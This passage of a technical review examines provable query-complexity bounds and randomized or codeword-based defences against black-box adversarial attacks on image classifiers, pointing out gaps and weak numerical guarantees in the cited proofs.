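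The single cap is a simplified model of the errors of a *quadratic neural network*, a small network whose decision boundary on this task is an ellipsoid. The claim that this network is at least as hard to attack as the cap is a conjecture. Describing an ellipsoid takes about d² numbers, so Głuch and Urbanke expect that roughly d² queries would be enough to attack the network.

They also give a bound that applies to many training algorithms and increases with accuracy. If the classifier has a natural error rate e and a white-box attacker can fool it on a share a of images, the query complexity is at least

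log₂(a/(3Ce)).

The constant C comes from a condition on the training algorithm: no image within ε of a real one may be mislabeled for more than a share C × e of training sets. Even with C = 1, the bound is low. For a classifier with a 5% error rate that a white-box attacker fools on 90% of images, it guarantees only that an attacker needs at least three queries. For a quadratic network trained on the spheres, with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and a white-box attacker that could fool it on half of the points, the bound is 64 queries.

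The condition on C also excludes adversarial examples that transfer between networks. If an altered image fools nearly every network trained for a task, and e is 5%, C has to be about 20. The formula then gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

### A defence for any classifier

Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, had earlier described a defence that works with any two-label classifier f, without access to its internals. It assumes that images of different classes are always at least a distance Δ apart, and it needs a supply of unlabelled images. The new classifier g works as follows:

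1. Divide the space of all images at random into cells, each at most Δ across.
2. Find the cell that contains the input x.
3. Run f on other images from the data that fall into the same cell, and return the most common label.

The error rate of g is at most twice that of f. Because the cells are no larger than the distance between the classes, all real images in one cell have the same true label. The majority can be wrong only if f mislabels at least half of the images in the cell, so g makes at most two errors for each error of f. If f is wrong on 5% of images, g is wrong on at most 10%. g may also make fewer errors than f, since the majority corrects f in cells where f is mostly right.

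An attacker succeeds only if g already mislabels the cell of the starting image or the candidate falls into a different cell. For two images at most ε apart in L2 distance, the second event has a probability of at most c√d × ε/Δ, where d is the number of pixel values and c an unspecified constant. The attacker's average success rate on one answer is therefore at most

2e + c√d × ε/Δ,

with e now standing for the error rate of f.

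This bound holds if the operator draws a new partition for every query. If the operator keeps one partition for K queries, the second term is multiplied by K, because each query gives the attacker another chance to find a cell boundary.

Repeated attempts help the attacker whether the partition is new each time or fixed. Suppose e is 5% and the second term is 2%, so the limit for a single attempt is 12%. With a new partition each time, an attacker with ten attempts on each image could succeed on up to 1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 72% of images. With one fixed partition, resending the same candidate doesn't help, and ten different candidates succeed on at most 10% + 10 × 2% = 30% of images. The fixed partition gives the better guarantee here, but that guarantee weakens with every further query, while the limit for a single answer from a new partition stays at 12%.

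Głuch and Urbanke later restated this result as a query complexity of at least the order of Δ/(√d × ε). In the restatement, the partition stays fixed because the random numbers are part of the training. The restatement does not quite fit their definition of query complexity. If ε is tiny and g makes some natural errors, even a white-box attacker can barely raise g's error rate. An attacker who changes nothing then reaches more than half of the white-box score, so the query complexity is zero, although the formula gives a large number. The 2019 version avoids this problem because it limits the success rate itself.

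For images, the permitted changes are extremely small. With 28 × 28 pixels, √d is 28. If Δ is 5 and c is 1, keeping the second term at 2% requires an ε of 0.0036, which is smaller than changing one pixel by one of the 255 steps of grey in an ordinary image file. At ε = 0.5, the second term is 2.8, so the bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

The defence is also impractical to run. The simplest partition in the 2019 paper consists of cubes, and with Δ = 5 it would divide the space of these images into more than 10⁵⁰⁰ cells. Almost every cell would contain no images from which to take a majority. Głuch and Urbanke suggest using random points from the cell instead, but this loses the guarantee, because f may behave in any way on inputs that don't resemble real images.

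### Random groupings as a secret key

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) builds a classifier from many small ones and bases its security on an assumption about a single small one, as cryptographers do with encryption schemes.

For the ten digits, the construction could use M = 100 networks. For each network, the operator tosses a coin for every digit to divide the digits into two groups, and trains the network to tell the groups apart. A digit's 100 coin tosses form its *codeword*. The classifier runs all 100 networks on an image and finds the codeword closest to their outputs. If less than a fraction r of the outputs differ from that codeword, the classifier returns that codeword's digit. Otherwise it abstains, which counts as a failure for the attacker.

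The operator tosses the coins once, before training, and keeps the results secret, so repeating a query always gives the same answer. With r = 0.1, an attacker who wants a 4 to pass as a 9 has to get more than 90 of the 100 answers to match the codeword of 9. About 50 already match, because the codewords of 4 and 9 agree there by chance. The attacker has to change more than 40 of the other 50 answers without knowing how the networks that produce them group the remaining eight digits.

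The assumption concerns one such network, a *random binary classifier*, and an attacker who cannot query it. The attacker fixes a perturbation for a given image and target class. The operator then draws a random grouping that separates the true class from the target class, and trains the network. Let δ be the probability that the perturbation fails to change the network's answer. Shi and colleagues assume that no permitted perturbation makes δ too small: for every c > 0, δ is at least 1/N^c once the number of classes N is large enough.

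If the perturbation fails on a share δ of the networks that separate the two classes, about Mδ/2 answers still disagree with the target's codeword. The attack succeeds only if fewer than Mr disagree. For r below δ/2, the probability of this is at most

exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

With δ = 0.4 and r = 0.1, the limit is 14% for 100 networks and about 2 in a billion for 1,000. An untargeted attacker succeeds with any of the N − 1 wrong labels, so the limit should be N − 1 times as high. The proof includes this factor, but the final formula leaves it out.

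### What the reduction achieves

The formula applies directly to an attacker who makes no queries. Shi and colleagues extend it to attackers who do through a *reduction*, an argument that turns any successful attack on the full classifier into a successful attack on one random binary classifier:

1. Suppose an attack breaks the full classifier with Q queries that the attacker fixes in advance.
2. An attacker who faces only one random binary classifier, without query access, trains the other M − 1 networks privately. This is possible because the training data and algorithm are public.
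3. The attacker runs the attack from step 1 on this private collection.
4. If the missing network would not have changed any answer, the attack produces the same perturbation as it would against the full classifier, and this perturbation also fools the missing network with high probability.

If the assumption is true, no such attack can exist. This helps a tester because a single network without query access is much easier to study than the full classifier with query access. Modest robustness in the single network is enough, provided δ stays above 2r, because a large number of networks turns it into strong robustness.

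However, the treatment of queries in step 4 seems to have a gap. The proof treats the networks' answers as unrelated to the codewords, although the networks are trained to reproduce them. On that basis, it concludes that the chance of one network deciding an answer is negligible. For N = 10, M = 100, r = 0.1 and a million queries, its formula gives less than one in a billion. But suppose an attacker sends an unclear 4 on which each network is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. About 13% of the time, the number of wrong answers is right at the threshold, and one network's answer determines whether the output is "4" or an abstention. Label-based attacks look for this kind of query.

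The proof also requires the attacker to choose all queries before seeing any answer, so it does not cover the Square Attack, HopSkipJump or any other attack that uses one answer to choose the next query. Shi and colleagues tested an attacker who trains a substitute over ten rounds of queries. The classifier resisted well when r was low, but this result again measures only one attack.

The assumption is unproved, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Proving it would require a theory of how networks trained on random groupings respond to every permitted perturbation. Instead, they offer an experiment on CIFAR-10 that tests 40 random binary classifiers against two attacks prepared on an ordinary ten-class network. For most pairs of classes, the perturbations failed often enough, but many images were vulnerable when the target was "frog". Shi and colleagues suspect that the networks learn to detect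 frogs separately, whatever other classes are in the same group.

A better attack could reduce δ for other classes too, so this evidence has the weakness the proof was meant to remove. A test with ten classes also cannot confirm a claim about what happens once N is large enough.

### The distance to real image classifiers

Attackers can use far more queries than these theorems guarantee against. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) mentions an earlier test on an adversarially trained MNIST classifier that ran the Square Attack 50 times with 20,000 queries each, or a million in total. Its own attack on that classifier also uses a million queries per image. A lower bound proportional to d, as in the spheres example, would be on the order of 784 queries for these images, and nobody has proved even that for this classifier.

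*Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access* (2026) proves bounds for individual inputs, but these are on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, not on the number of queries. If the lower bound for an input is above the permitted distance, no adversarial example exists within that distance, and if the upper bound is below it, one does. When the permitted distance lies between the two bounds, the paper recommends running stronger attacks, so the tester still has to rely on measurement.

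Głuch and Urbanke say a satisfactory result would be an efficient defence that needs only black-box access to a classifier and raises its query complexity to the order of 2^d. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, an attack would then need more queries than any attacker could conceivably make. The guarantee of their own defence is proportional to 1/√d, so it weakens as images get larger.
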